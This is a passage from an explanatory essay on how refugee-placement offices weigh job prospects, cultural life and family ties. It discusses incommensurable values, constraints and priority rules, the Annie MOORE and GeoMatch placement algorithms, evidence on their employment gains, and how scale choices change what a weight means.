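Chang answers that people who won't sell a friendship usually think that friendship matters more than money, which is a comparison. She also observes that people sometimes need to compare goods of this kind. Placement looks like one of those occasions. The official has a practical reason to compare A with C, so Anderson's own test doesn't show that the comparison is pointless. Anderson's question about what people owe one another is harder to include in a score. If a state has a duty to children not to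 separate them from their parents, that duty remains however high the chance of a job.

A blunter reply appeals to scarcity and says that whoever picks A has traded the aunt for better job prospects, with or without a written weight. That is true, but a single choice of A at 60% over C at 30% shows only that the official did not treat C's advantages as worth more than 30 percentage points. It doesn't show the rate at which the official would trade those advantages for job prospects.

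More choices might narrow the limits, but only if they are consistent. Suppose an officer sends one family to C when A offers a 62% chance of work, then sends a similar family to A when the chance there is 58%. If the officer was applying a rate, the first decision implies that C's advantages were worth 32 points or more, and the second implies 28 or less. No single rate fits both decisions, just as none fits the choices of Broome's student. An economist might call this a mistake and advise the officer to settle on a number. That may be good advice, but it isn't evidence that the officer already had a rate.

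A choice also doesn't show that the gain made up for the loss, just as the mayor's highway did not replace the forest. Anderson's objection therefore doesn't rule out scoring where places are scarce, but it does count against describing 18 points as what a sister is worth. The official can defend the figure more modestly, as the rate the office uses to assign towns.

### Rankings that need no rate

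Some comparisons don't require weights. Hedden and Muñoz, in *Dimensions of Value*, defend a principle called Strong Pareto: if one option is better in one respect and at least as good in every other, it is better overall. Under this principle, A+ is better than A regardless of how family ties are weighed.

Chang objects that improving something in one respect can make it worse overall, because there can be too much of a good thing. Hedden and Muñoz reply that such examples use the wrong respect. They define a dimension of value as a genuine and distinct way of being good or bad, to which overall value responds. If a family would rather live across town from its relatives than on the same street, closeness itself isn't a dimension in this sense, and an official should instead score how well a location matches the family's ideal distance.

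They also show that a slightly more generous principle fails. This principle ranks one option above another if the first is better in one respect and not worse in any other. Because "not worse" includes cases where the two options are unranked on a criterion, the principle can rank options in a circle. In the following example, three other towns offer each member of a family either rewarding work (or school) or good company. Neither kind of life is better than the other, nor are they equal, and a plus sign marks a slightly better version.

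| | Town D | Town E | Town F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | work | company+ | company |
| Father | company | work | company+ |
| Daughter | company+ | company | work |

D is better than E for the daughter and unranked for her parents, so by the generous principle D is better overall. By the same reasoning, E is better than F because of the mother, and F is better than D because of the father, so the official could keep switching to a better option forever.

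An official who can't rank a town with a mosque against a town with a Kurdish-language school may be tempted to give both 0.5 for cultural life. The scoring table then shows a tie instead of the official's inability to rank the towns, and the smallest difference in job chances decides between them.

Hedden and Muñoz also consider whether a dimension's importance can vary with context. Relatives may matter more to a family with small children than to one with grown-up children. In such cases, Hedden and Muñoz advise looking for deeper dimensions before concluding that overall value depends on something other than the dimensions. Here the deeper dimensions might be childcare and company, which an aunt provides in different amounts to different households. Giving closeness the same weight for every household would miss that difference.

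Strong Pareto is silent once each town leads on a different criterion, which is the usual situation. (Arrow's theorem, a result about combining rankings, limits what anyone can do with each criterion's order alone.)

### False precision in computed rankings

Software that scores everyone can obscure the possibility that some pairs have no ranking. In *Computing Apples and Oranges*, Sahlgren and Laitinen imagine a technology company that uses machine learning to rank applicants for a job as an ethicist. Alex and Bill are academic philosophers, and Connie is a computer scientist with industry experience. The system might score Alex at 0.90 and Bill at 0.89, perhaps because Alex has published one more paper. It will also score Connie, but one more paper seems a poor reason to rank a philosopher above her. Sahlgren and Laitinen warn of "quasi-precision", where exact outputs represent a concept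 that may not be that exact.

The remedy depends on why the recruiters can't rank the candidates. If they just don't know who is better, they could find out from a good enough model. If Alex and Connie are on a par, the system should produce a partial order, which leaves some pairs unranked. Sahlgren and Laitinen also discuss Nien-hê Hsieh's proposal that some values are "clumpy", meaning that all candidates in a band are exactly equal for the purpose at hand, like essays with the same grade.

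Bands are simple to use. A placement office might, for example, treat towns whose scores are within 0.05 of each other as equal. Hedden and Muñoz object that a town slightly better than another in every respect can fall into the same band, so the office would have to call the two equally good. That is hard to accept if every respect counts.

GeoMatch, the Swiss placement tool, largely avoids these problems because it predicts only employment. A tool that pursued jobs, culture and family together would face them. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) argues that the way AI agents work when built to optimize several objectives at once prevents them from identifying incommensurable options. If so, a designer who wants a system to flag hard cases has to build that in separately. Chang recommends doing this and having the system pass those cases to people.

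### Three options for the designer

The simplest approach is to set a rate of exchange between the criteria and publish it. Canada's ranking system in effect sets one by giving 15 points for a sibling and 20 for a year in a high-wage occupation. Publishing a rate ensures that like cases are treated alike and gives critics something definite to challenge. A department can also hardly avoid setting a rate, because if it has 6,000 invitations to send, it has to draw a line somewhere, even between candidates who are on a par. But it can't infer from its own rate that the candidate just above the line is better than the one just below.

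Alternatively, the designer can accept a range of weights and rank one option above another only if it scores higher under every weighting in the range. In the next table, the weight on culture stays at 0.2 while weight shifts from jobs to family.

| Weight on family | Weight on jobs | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.60 | **0.60** | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 0.55 | **0.55** | **0.55** | 0.33 |
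| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.54** | 0.38 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | **0.52** | 0.48 |
| 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.51 | **0.53** |

If reasonable people put the family weight anywhere from 0.20 to 0.30, C is ruled out because A and B both beat it at every weight in that range, but A and B remain unranked. Checking the two ends of the range is enough because each total changes at a steady rate between them. If the range extends to 0.40, B still beats C at every weight. If it extends to 0.45, nothing is ruled out. The method is therefore more useful when the range is narrower, and somebody has to justify the range.

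Unlike a single total, this method can reproduce the small-improvement pattern. As before, A+ is A with the chance of a job raised to 62%. A+ scores higher than A at every family weight from 0.20 to 0.30. It scores higher than B at a weight of 0.20 but lower at 0.30, where A+ scores 0.533 and B scores 0.54. The method therefore ranks A+ above A but ranks neither against B.

This works only if officials compare the totals under each weighting. A's total ranges from 0.50 to 0.60 and A+'s from about 0.53 to 0.64. These ranges overlap, so officials who compared only the ranges would not even count A+ as better than A.

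The range of weights fits Broome's view most directly, where each weighting is a sharpening. It also resembles Wlodek Rabinowicz's account of parity, on which two options are on a par if it is reasonable to prefer either one. Chang, however, argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that intervals of value cannot represent parity.

The designer's remaining option is to leave the unranked cases to another procedure, such as the family's own choice, a panel or a lottery. Herlitz, in *Incommensurability and healthcare priority setting*, argues that accepting unranked options can help combine substantive criteria with a fair process. The criteria would narrow the options, and the process would decide among those left. Finnish anti-discrimination law has a similar rule for hiring. Sahlgren and Laitinen report that an employer may choose a member of an underrepresented group from among applicants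 with "roughly the same qualifications". They add that what counts as "roughly the same" depends on whether one thinks in terms of parity or of bands.

Designers also have to decide which options reach the second stage. They could admit every town that no other town beats across the whole range of weights, or they could follow the philosopher Isaac Levi and admit only options that come first on at least one relevant consideration. The first rule would admit a compromise town that always comes second, behind town A under some weights and behind town C under others. Levi's rule would exclude it, which seems too strict if the town is only just behind each time, since a cautious family might reasonably prefer it.

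Under either rule, before using the other procedure, the office should remove any option that is worse than another available option under every weighting. If A and A+ were separate towns, both would be unranked against B, and an office might put all three into a lottery because it considered them too close to call. The lottery could then send the family to A even though A+, which is better under every weighting, still had room.

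## Separating rights, minimums and quotas from what is weighed

In every total so far, the official could give up some of one good for enough of another, but some goods shouldn't be traded this way. Suppose the father of the family needs dialysis and only town C has a clinic. The official could make dialysis a fourth criterion with a tenth of the total weight, shrinking the other weights in proportion. B would still win, with 0.49 against 0.45 for A and 0.44 for C, and the father would go to a town where nobody can treat him. With a fifth of the weight on dialysis, C would win, but it would still lose to a new town that had no clinic and scored perfectly on the other three criteria.

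### Constraints, minimums, quotas and weights

The official should make dialysis a constraint, so that no other advantage can make up for the missing clinic. A and B then drop out before anyone adds up scores.

A minimum allows trade-offs only among the options that meet it. If the official requires at least a 40% chance of work, C drops out and the official weighs A against B as before, so B wins. With a minimum of 50%, only A is left. Minimums suit goods such as income, where people need a certain amount but can have more or less beyond that. Their weakness is that a town at 49% is excluded however good it is otherwise, while a town at 50% stays in.

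A quota reserves a share of the places for a group. Town B might have ten openings and keep three for single-parent families. The official has to look at all the chosen families to tell whether the quota is met, and still needs a score to choose among the single-parent families. If those families would have received three places on their scores alone, the quota changes nothing. Canada's separate invitation rounds for French speakers work similarly.

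A weight is appropriate only if the official accepts that enough of the other goods could make up for any loss of this one.

### When a bonus is really a priority rule

Canada's 600 points for a provincial nomination work like a priority rule rather than a weight, even though they are added to the same sum as everything else. By comparison, the sibling, French and spouse points together come to at most 105. A candidate without a nomination can outrank a nominated one only with a lead of more than 600 points on everything else, and hardly any two eligible candidates could be that far apart, so raising the bonus to 900 would barely change the order. The department could have written the same policy as "nominated candidates first, then everyone else by score".

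A bonus works as a priority rule when it is larger than the biggest gap the other criteria can create between two places. The totals for the three towns run from 0 to 1, so a bonus of more than 1 for the town where the relatives live would always place the family there.

Unlike a constraint, a priority rule always produces an answer. If nobody in the pool has a nomination, the department considers the other candidates. The rule also doesn't limit how many invitations go to nominated candidates, who could take them all if provinces could nominate without limit. The federal government prevents this by capping each province's nominations.

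Strict priority is much harder to defend for a good that comes in degrees, such as closeness to relatives, than for a yes-or-no fact such as a nomination. Suppose the official always chooses the town closest to the relatives and uses job chances only to break ties. One town is 5 km from the mother's sister and offers a 20% chance of work, while another is 6 km away and offers 60%. The official would have to pick the nearer town, lowering the chance of work by 40 percentage points to save one kilometer. An official who wants family to come first would do better to set a distance that counts as close enough and then compare job chances among the towns within it.

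### What the law requires for families

The law does much more to keep parents, children and spouses together than to let them live near wider kin.

Article 9 of the Convention on the Rights of the Child comes closest to a constraint. A state must not separate children from their parents against their will unless the competent authorities, subject to review by a court, find that separation is necessary for the child's best interests. Better job prospects for the parents would not be a sufficient reason. The article also recognizes that detention or deportation may separate children from their parents. Article 10, on families in different countries, is weaker. It requires states to handle applications for reunification in a "positive, humane and expeditious manner", but does not require them to admit anyone. The United States has signed the convention but not ratified it.

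Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects family life but lets a state interfere with it where the interference is lawful and necessary for certain aims, including the country's economic well-being. The European Court of Human Rights applied this test to placement in two 2010 judgments, *Agraw v. Switzerland* and *Mengesha Kimfe v. Switzerland*. Two women from Ethiopia, whose asylum claims had failed but who could not be returned, had to live in different cantons from their husbands for about five years. The Court accepted that spreading asylum seekers fairly among the cantons was a legitimate aim, but found that it did not justify keeping the couples apart.

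States have more freedom over who may enter. In *Abdulaziz, Cabales and Balkandali v. United Kingdom* (1985), the Court held that they have no general duty to accept a married couple's choice of country. But Denmark made people with temporary protection wait three years before they could apply to bring a spouse, and in *M.A. v. Denmark* (2021) the Court found a violation, largely because the rule left no room to assess individual cases. The Court did not object to a wait of two years.

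The 1951 Refugee Convention contains no right to family unity. The conference that adopted it called family unity an essential right of the refugee, but in a recommendation that does not bind states.

Wider kin have much weaker claims. The European Court normally treats the bond between adult siblings as family life only if one depends on the other in ways that go beyond ordinary affection. Without such dependence, the family in the example would have no claim under Article 8 to live near the mother's sister. The Refugee Convention does give recognized refugees the right to choose where they live, subject to the rules for foreigners generally, so the family may be able to move near her later. US law gives siblings a modest role in initial placement. The Immigration and Nationality Act directs the federal refugee office to avoid, where practicable, placing refugees in areas that already have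 a heavy concentration of them, but lifts this restriction for a refugee with a spouse, parent, sibling or child there.

These rules suggest treating the household as a constraint and having a person, rather than a formula, decide on exceptions. A government can give weight, or even priority, to closeness to a sister, but human rights law seldom requires it.

### How Annie MOORE places a family

HIAS, a US resettlement agency, began using a program called Annie MOORE in May 2018 to recommend which of its local offices should receive each refugee family. Staff had previously matched families to offices by hand, one at a time. *Placement Optimization in Refugee Resettlement* (2021), by Ahani, Andersson and colleagues, explains how they built the program.

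The program first estimates each working-age refugee's chance of having a job 90 days after arrival, for each office, using records of people who arrived between 2010 and 2016. It adds up these chances within a family to get v, the number of family members expected to find work there. It then looks for the set of placements that makes the sum over all families as large as possible:

maximize Σ vᵢₗ zᵢₗ

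Here zᵢₗ is 1 if family i goes to office l and 0 if it doesn't. The placements have to satisfy three conditions:

- Σₗ zᵢₗ ≤ 1, so a family goes to one office at most.
- zᵢₗ ≤ aᵢₗ, where aᵢₗ is 0 if the office can't support the family's language or nationality, or lacks support for single parents or large families when the family needs it.
- minₗₖ ≤ Σᵢ sᵢₖ zᵢₗ ≤ maxₗₖ, where sᵢₖ is how much of service k the family needs. This keeps the demand for places, housing, school seats and English classes within what each office can offer. The lower limit can ensure that every office receives a steady number of people.

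Each z belongs to a whole family, so the program cannot send a mother and her son to different offices. Staff can switch off the service conditions, but not the requirement to keep families together.

The program handles relatives outside the household by fixing z in advance. If two adult brothers arrive as separate cases, it assigns them to the same office. If a family already has relatives in the United States, it sends the family to the office near them. Only about a third of cases have no such ties, and the program is free to place those.

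Annie therefore never weighs relatives against jobs. Under its rules, the family in the three-town example would go to C, where the mother's sister lives, without any comparison between the 30% chance of work there and the 60% chance in A. Wider kin count for far more under these rules than under Article 8. Nobody knows how this affects employment. The researchers left families with US ties out of their data because relatives can help newcomers find work, so the program's estimates might understate how well such families do near their kin.

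### What each rule costs in jobs

To measure how much a constraint reduces the best achievable result, an analyst solves the problem with and without it and compares the results. The researchers did this for the 329 cases without US ties that HIAS placed in fiscal year 2017, which included 498 people of working age. Their model predicted 157.9 jobs from the placements staff had made, and the true figure was 159. The table shows what the program could have achieved with the same number of places at each office.

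| Rules in force | Expected jobs | Gain over staff placements | Cases left unplaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity only | 213.0 | 35% | 0 |
| Capacity and services | 208.3 | 32% | 3 |
| The same, with an average case size of at least 2.5 at each office | 193.0 | 22% | 3 |
| The same, with an average case size of at least 3 | 169.6 | 7% | 79 |

The service rules reduced the expected number of jobs by 4.8, or about 2%. Without them, the program would have sent 70 cases to an office that lacked something they needed, so the loss is roughly one job for every 15 cases protected. That seems small. The true loss is probably smaller still, because the three unplaced cases count as having no jobs, whereas staff would have found them a place. Letting each office take up to 10% more people would have recovered almost the whole loss. Staff had broken these rules in about 12% of the 2017 cases, mostly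 over language.

Without a rule on case size, the program tended to send single people to a few offices with good job prospects and larger families elsewhere, which the other offices might have considered unfair. Requiring each office to average at least 2.5 people per case prevented this but resulted in about 15 fewer jobs. With a minimum of 3, the program failed to place 79 cases containing 89 people, mostly single refugees. The average case that year had only 2.55 people, so the program could reach 3 everywhere only by leaving small households out. When the researchers also required each office to fill at least 90% of its places, no solution existed.

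Each added rule can only shrink the set of permitted placements, so the best total stays the same or falls. How much a rule lowers the total depends on which others are in force. With the 2.5 minimum in place, the service rules lower it by 3.8 jobs instead of 4.8.

The same comparison works for the three towns. A rule that the family must live near its relatives moves it from B to C and lowers its total from 0.54 to 0.38. That difference depends on the weights the rule was meant to override, so it is more informative to tell the official how each good changes. The family loses 15 percentage points of job chance and 0.6 on the cultural scale, and gains 0.7 on closeness.

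Ahani, Andersson and colleagues summarize the gain in employment as 22% to 38%. The top figure assumes that offices could take 10% more people and that the service rules were not applied. The range excludes the runs with a minimum average of 3, where the gain was 7% to 12% when there was a solution. All these figures are predictions from the same model that was used to choose the placements. Resampling the estimates changed the results by less than 2% in almost every scenario, which suggests that random error is small, but resampling can't detect systematic error in the data. For instance, staff may have sent promising workers to certain offices for reasons that nobody recorded. The Swiss trial of GeoMatch tested a different tool in a different country, but its gain of about a tenth is a reason to expect less than 22%.

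### The price of a place during the year

The original method placed refugees week by week, so the office that was best for many of them filled up early, partly with people who would have done almost as well elsewhere. *Dynamic Placement in Refugee Resettlement*, by Ahani and colleagues, describes a later version that weighs the benefit of filling a place now against the place's estimated value to later arrivals.

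The software simulates the arrivals for the rest of the year by drawing on recent cases and finds the best placements for all of them. It then works out how much total expected employment would rise if a given office had one more place. Economists call this a shadow price, and it measures what the capacity limit costs at the margin. A family's adjusted score for an office is

uᵢₗ − sᵢpₗ

where u is the number of family members expected to find work, s is the size of the family and p is the price of one place. Say a family of four could expect 1.2 jobs at one office, where a place costs 0.15, and 1.0 at another, where it costs 0.05. The adjusted scores are 0.6 and 0.8, so the family should go to the second office and leave the first for people who would gain more from it.

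Staff can overrule the recommendation. When they drag a family's tile towards another office, the background turns green if the family's expected jobs there outweigh the loss to later arrivals, and red if the loss is greater. Staff can also make exceptions to the constraints. If no permitted office has room, an officer raises a capacity limit or overrules an incompatibility.

The values the algorithm assigns to places are only as accurate as the forecast of how many people will come. In fiscal year 2018, arrivals reached 46% of the capacity the government had approved. Places were not scarce, but the algorithm reserved too many of them for people who never came.

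Some goals are better served by a weight in the score than by a fixed limit. For example, local offices want a steady flow of arrivals, and an agency could impose a weekly maximum. *Outcome-Driven Dynamic Refugee Assignment with Allocation Balancing* instead tested an algorithm that gives weight to even arrivals. In one setting, it cut waiting time by 88% and idle time by 76% while reducing employment by 2%.

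### Annie in 2026

It is unclear whether HIAS still uses Annie. The agency has had few people to place because the resettlement program has been closed to almost all new arrivals since 20 January 2025 (HIAS, 2025). Walker (2026), in *Almost every refugee Trump admitted in 2026 came from one country*, reports that the United States admitted 16,292 refugees in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, all but five of them from South Africa. The government raised the annual cap from 7,500 to 17,500 partway through the year, which is the kind of change that disrupts Annie's prices.

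The federal government has also taken over part of the decision. Under the Office of Refugee Resettlement's *Placement and Coordination (PC) Program* (2026), a funding notice, the office assigns each case to a provider, which serves the family itself or passes it to a local partner. An agency's software could therefore help only with the choice among its local partners. Placement plans are to prioritize locations where refugees can rejoin a relative or other US tie, "as well as services available and overall resettlement capacity". Local providers must serve people up to 100 miles away within the same state, so some families can join relatives who live far from the provider's office. The notice does not specify what happens when the relatives' town lacks a service the family needs, so officials could treat the tie as a strict priority or as one consideration among several.

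## Measuring the criteria and putting them on one scale

After the constraints have ruled out some towns, the official needs a number for every criterion in each remaining town. So far the example has used assumed values, such as a 45% chance of a job in B and 0.4 for cultural life in C. Agencies can forecast employment from the records of earlier arrivals. They have much less evidence for cultural life and family, and they tend to use whatever facts are already in the file.

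### Forecasting employment

The best-documented forecasts come from GeoMatch, the tool used in the Swiss trial. Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues introduced its method in *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment* (*Science*, 2018).

The software learns from records of past cases, which list each refugee's background (country of origin, language, gender, age and so on), where the authorities sent them, and whether they found work. It fits a separate model for each place, using only the people who went there, so it can detect traits that help in one place and not in another. Speaking French, for example, helps African refugees more in French-speaking cantons than in German-speaking ones. When somebody new arrives, the software uses these models to predict the person's chance of employment in each place. It then combines the predictions for each family and looks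 for the set of placements with the best average, within each place's capacity.

These forecasts, like those at HIAS, could be biased if past placements depended on unrecorded reasons. The risk is smaller in Switzerland because its officers allocate most cases almost at random.

"Employment" can also mean several things. The US records show whether a refugee had a job after 90 days, while the Swiss records cover several years. An early job is a fairly good sign of later work. In the Swiss data, people who were working at the end of their first calendar year were 43 percentage points more likely to be working at the end of their third. But the Swiss register contains no wages, so a job as a cleaner counts the same as a job as an engineer.

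The definition of employment can change how good a placement tool looks. In the Swiss trial, Bansak and colleagues found that GeoMatch raised the share of cases in which an adult held one job for at least six months by 5.6 percentage points. The effect on having any job during the three years was only 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 6.1.

### From individual forecasts to a family score

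The 2018 study's preferred score for a family is the chance that at least one member finds work. For two adults with chances a₁ and a₂, this is

1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

In the trial, the Swiss authorities asked for the average of the adults' predictions instead. The two rules can lead to different placements for the same couple.

| | First adult | Second adult | At least one works | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
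| Town G | 70% | 5% | **71.5%** | 37.5% |
| Town H | 40% | 40% | 64% | **40%** |

An official who mainly wants every household to have some income would choose G, while one who thinks each adult's job matters would choose H. Adding up the chances, as Annie MOORE does at HIAS, ranks the towns for any one family in the same order as averaging does, but gives larger families more influence over the total.

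The formula for "at least one" also assumes that one adult's success doesn't affect the other's. If both adults in H depend on the same factory, the true figure could be as low as 40%. If only one of them can work at a time because somebody has to look after the children, it could be as high as 80%.

The trial provides little evidence about which rule is better. Its 2,000 cases included 2,156 adults, so nearly all had a single adult, and just 16% of the adults were women. The trial is therefore weaker evidence for a family like the one in the example than for a young man arriving alone.

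### Back-tests and the field trial

In 2018, the researchers estimated the gains by back-testing the software on past arrivals who were not in the models' training data. They used it to reassign these people, keeping the number of cases in each place the same, and compared predicted employment with actual employment. For 919 refugees who came to the United States in the third quarter of 2016, the predicted employment rate after 90 days was 48%, compared with an actual rate of 34%. For 888 who came to Switzerland in 2013, the predicted third-year rate was 26%, compared with an actual 15%.

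But nobody actually moved, and the 48% and 26% figures, like the gains predicted for Annie, come from the same models that chose the placements. Suppose a refugee has a 45% chance of work in each of three towns, but the model's errors produce forecasts of 40%, 45% and 50%. The software picks the third town and reports a gain of 5 points over the average, although the true gain is zero. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* tested how large it could be with simulated refugees, for whom no placement rule could do better than chance. The 2018 method still reported gains of about 60%. This is a serious problem for the back-tests, which reported relative gains of 41% in the United States and 73% in Switzerland.

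GeoMatch's developers replied in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (2026), by Bansak, Paulson and colleagues. One of their checks leaves out the model's forecasts and uses only the refugees whom the US agency happened to send where GeoMatch would have sent them, giving more weight to people if few others went to the same place. With the original study's models and placements, this gave a gain of 14.2 percentage points, close to the original method's 13.2, with a confidence interval from −0.4 to 28.8. With newer data and models, the same check gave 4.3 points against 8.4, and its interval again included zero. Other checks, which combine the model with actual outcomes, had narrower intervals, and most of the results were statistically significant. The US gain is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

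The Swiss trial is better evidence because it compared people whom the authorities actually placed in different ways. In the 36th month after placement, 44.8% of adults in the control group had a job, and GeoMatch's recommendations raised that share by 4.6 percentage points. This was a little under half the 11-point gain that the 2018 back-test had predicted.

Over-optimism may be only part of the reason for the shortfall. Unlike the back-test, the trial had to keep several national groups in balance across the cantons, so the software could rarely send more people of one origin to the cantons where that group does well. The software also had fewer facts about each person and had to place cases one by one as they arrived. Under these limits, the model predicted that the recommendations would raise the share of months in work by 3.0 percentage points for people placed in 2022 and 2023, and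 the actual gain was 3.9. For those placed in 2020 and 2021, the model's predictions hardly distinguished the better cantons among those it ranked highly. Its training data came from the labor market before the pandemic. The 45% for town B could become inaccurate in the same way if the town's main employer closed.

### Proxies for cultural life

GeoMatch could in principle predict other outcomes where data exist, according to the Global Compact on Refugees' project description, *GeoMatch*. But cultural life is less well recorded than work. A Swiss employer has to contact the canton before taking on an asylum seeker, while nobody has to report that a family has found a congregation. Officials who want to score cultural life therefore use proxies, facts they hope correlate with it.

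The Swiss register includes nationality and self-reported language, ethnicity and religion. Immigration Policy Lab's *Harnessing AI For Refugee Placement* reports that staff at Lutheran Immigration and Refugee Service, a US resettlement agency, consider language, housing, medical needs and relatives already in the country. An office can also count how many people of the same origin live in each region, as researchers studying ethnic networks do.

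Nationality is the most complete of these records and perhaps the least informative about culture. *Ethnic networks can foster the economic integration of refugees* (Martén, Hainmueller and Hangartner, 2019) lists China among the main countries of origin in its Swiss sample, but these refugees are from Tibet. A count of Chinese citizens in a canton would presumably also include engineers from Shanghai. Counts by language or ethnicity avoid this problem, but the Swiss ones cover only people who came through the asylum system from 1994 on, and some records are blank.

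Even an accurate count of co-nationals shows only that a community exists. The average refugee in the sample had 570 co-nationals in the canton, who might live an hour away, worship differently or support the government that the refugee fled. A town with 50 co-nationals and a well-run cultural center might suit a family better than a town with 500 and no center.

Inferring a person's practices from their country of origin is even riskier. The inference is especially weak for refugees, because persecution for religion or ethnicity is one of the grounds for asylum. An Iranian who fled after converting to Christianity would gain nothing from a score that rewards nearby mosques, and might be less safe near them. The official should find out what a family's members want to be able to do, such as attend Friday prayers or send a daughter to classes in her first language, and then check which towns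 offer it.

The law also limits the use of such data. Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data that reveal ethnic origin or religious belief unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that the article also covers data that reveal a sensitive fact only indirectly, so it may still apply to an office that guesses religion from other details. Consent is a doubtful basis when the person asking for it also decides where the family will live. In the United States, the Immigration and Nationality Act requires agencies to provide federally funded refugee services without regard to race, religion or nationality. These rules probably allow an office to help a family find the congregation it asks for, but a formula that gave every Syrian the same score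 for mosques would be much harder to defend.

### Measuring closeness to relatives

Family ties look easier to measure because an office can record who the relatives are and where they live, but it still has to decide which relatives count. Swiss courts have been strict about this when refugees ask to change canton. *Migration, Language, and Employment* (Hangartner and Schmid, 2021) reviewed the main appeals and found that successful ones mostly involved a spouse, a registered partner or minor children. The court turned down a woman with a serious mental illness whose brother lived in another canton. A placement score could include some points for the brother, but a record of his address would not show whether he was able to care for her or whether the two were on speaking terms.

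Distance then has to be converted to a score, which depends on the shape of the scale. Suppose the mother's sister lives in C, two hours from B and five hours from A. On a scale that falls evenly from 1 at zero hours to 0 at five hours, B would score 0.6. The official gave it 0.3, which treats most of the benefit as lost within the first two hours. That is sensible if the family needs her to collect the children from school. If they mainly want to see her at weekends, 0.6 may be more accurate.

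With the second set of weights from the first table (0.6 for jobs and 0.2 each for culture and family), this change alone raises B's score from 0.56 to 0.62, moving it above A's 0.60.

### When one fact enters the score twice

Some proxies for culture also affect employment. Hangartner and Schmid measured how a shared language affects employment, using 5,043 refugees from French-speaking and English-speaking African countries. Swiss officials had assigned them to cantons almost at random. The researchers compared French speakers in French-speaking and German-speaking cantons, then used the English speakers to account for other differences between the two regions, such as the state of the labor market.

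French speakers in the French-speaking cantons were 10.6 percentage points more likely to find work in their first five years, a relative increase of 171%. This implies that only about 6% would have found work without the language match. To check that the effect came from language and not from a wider cultural similarity between France's former colonies and French-speaking Switzerland, the researchers tested people from former Belgian colonies and found the same result.

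Having co-nationals nearby also helps refugees find work, but less. Martén and colleagues found that a refugee in a canton with 10% more people of the same nationality was 0.3 percentage points more likely to be working three years after arrival. Their model implies that doubling the size of the community adds about 2 percentage points. Word of mouth seems to be part of the explanation. On average, 36% of a refugee's co-workers had the same nationality, compared with 23% when the researchers shuffled people at random among similar jobs. Defining the community by language or ethnicity instead of nationality gave similar results.

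Earlier evidence on such networks was mixed. Martén and colleagues cite studies from Denmark and Sweden that found higher earnings but no increase in employment, and one from Germany in which the gain in employment faded quickly and wages fell. *Policies for Refugee Integration* (Hainmueller 2026), a review of 181 publications, lists the question of whether findings transfer between settings among the field's major gaps. Putting the Swiss figures directly into a Canadian score would therefore be unwise.

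Suppose a French-speaking refugee could be placed in either of two Swiss towns that differ only in language. The job forecast already includes the French-speaking town's 10.6-point advantage, because GeoMatch uses native language as a predictor. If jobs have a weight of 0.5 and 30 points of job chance cover the range from 0 to 1, this advantage adds 10.6 ÷ 30 × 0.5 = 0.18 to the town's score. If the cultural criterion also gives the town 0.5 for the shared language, with a weight of 0.2, the score rises by another 0.10.

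As with closeness to relatives, whether the extra 0.10 is double counting depends on why the official included it. The job forecast already covers the help a shared language gives in finding work, but not benefits such as chatting with neighbors or following a sermon. One way to separate the two is to count under culture only how much better the French-speaking town would be if both towns offered the same chance of work.

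Removing native language from the forecasting model would not solve the problem, because nationality carries much of the same information. It would also make the forecasts worse. It is better to leave the forecast as it is and define the cultural criterion more narrowly.

### Why a weight means nothing without its scale

When the official first compared the three towns, the worst job chance (30%) scored 0 and the best (60%) scored 1. It would seem just as natural to use the percentages as they stand, so that 0% scores 0 and 100% scores 1. The job scores then become 0.60, 0.45 and 0.30. With the same weights as before, 0.5 for jobs, 0.2 for culture and 0.3 for family, the totals are:

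- A: 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.30
- B: 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.515
- C: 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.53

C wins, although B won before and nobody has changed a weight or learned anything new about the towns.

The reason is that the new scale makes each percentage point of job chance count for less. On the first scale, 30 points of job chance were worth 0.5, so one point was worth 0.5 ÷ 30, or about 0.0167. Going from the worst to the best score for closeness adds 0.3, which makes up for a loss of 0.3 ÷ 0.0167 = 18 points. On the new scale, one point is worth 0.5 ÷ 100 = 0.005, and the same gain in closeness makes up for 0.3 ÷ 0.005 = 60 points. In general,

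trade-off rate = (weight on family ÷ weight on jobs) × width of the job scale

where the width is the number of percentage points between a score of 0 and a score of 1. The next table adds a scale between the two.

| Job chance scored 0 and 1 | A | B | C | Loss of job chance that full closeness makes up for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 60% | 0.50 | **0.54** | 0.38 | 18 points |
| 10% and 70% | 0.42 | **0.58** | 0.55 | 36 points |
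| 0% and 100% | 0.30 | 0.515 | **0.53** | 60 points |

So the rule that "jobs count for half" is incomplete until the scale is also chosen. On the widest scale, the gap between the best and worst towns for work adds only 0.15 to A's lead over C, while closeness, with a weight of 0.3, can add 0.3. Jobs then have less influence than closeness, despite having the largest weight.

Stretching the scale to fit the available towns has the opposite fault of exaggerating small differences. Suppose the official has only two towns left, which offer a 46% and a 44% chance of work, and the relatives live in the second. If 44% scores 0 and 46% scores 1, full closeness to relatives makes up for a loss of just 1.2 percentage points in the chance of work. If the towns score equally on culture, the official would send the family away from its relatives for a chance of work only 2 percentage points higher.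 The scale also changes whenever a town with an unusually high or low chance of work joins or leaves the list, which can change the order of the other towns.

An office that places many families should fix its scales in advance, for instance from the range of job chances it sees over a year, and choose weights to suit those scales. If it later widens a scale, it has to raise the weight in the same proportion to keep the same policy. People who set weights often adjust them too little when a scale changes.

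Another remedy is to assign points directly, without separate weights and scales, as Canada does when it gives 15 points for a sibling. The official's original policy for the three towns would then give 1 point for each percentage point of job chance, up to 12 points for cultural life and up to 18 for closeness to relatives. A would get 60 points, B 62.4 and C 52.8, the same order as in the first table. The maximum score for closeness would be worth 18 percentage points of job chance, and this trade-off would no longer depend on where the job scale starts and ends.

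## Setting the weights

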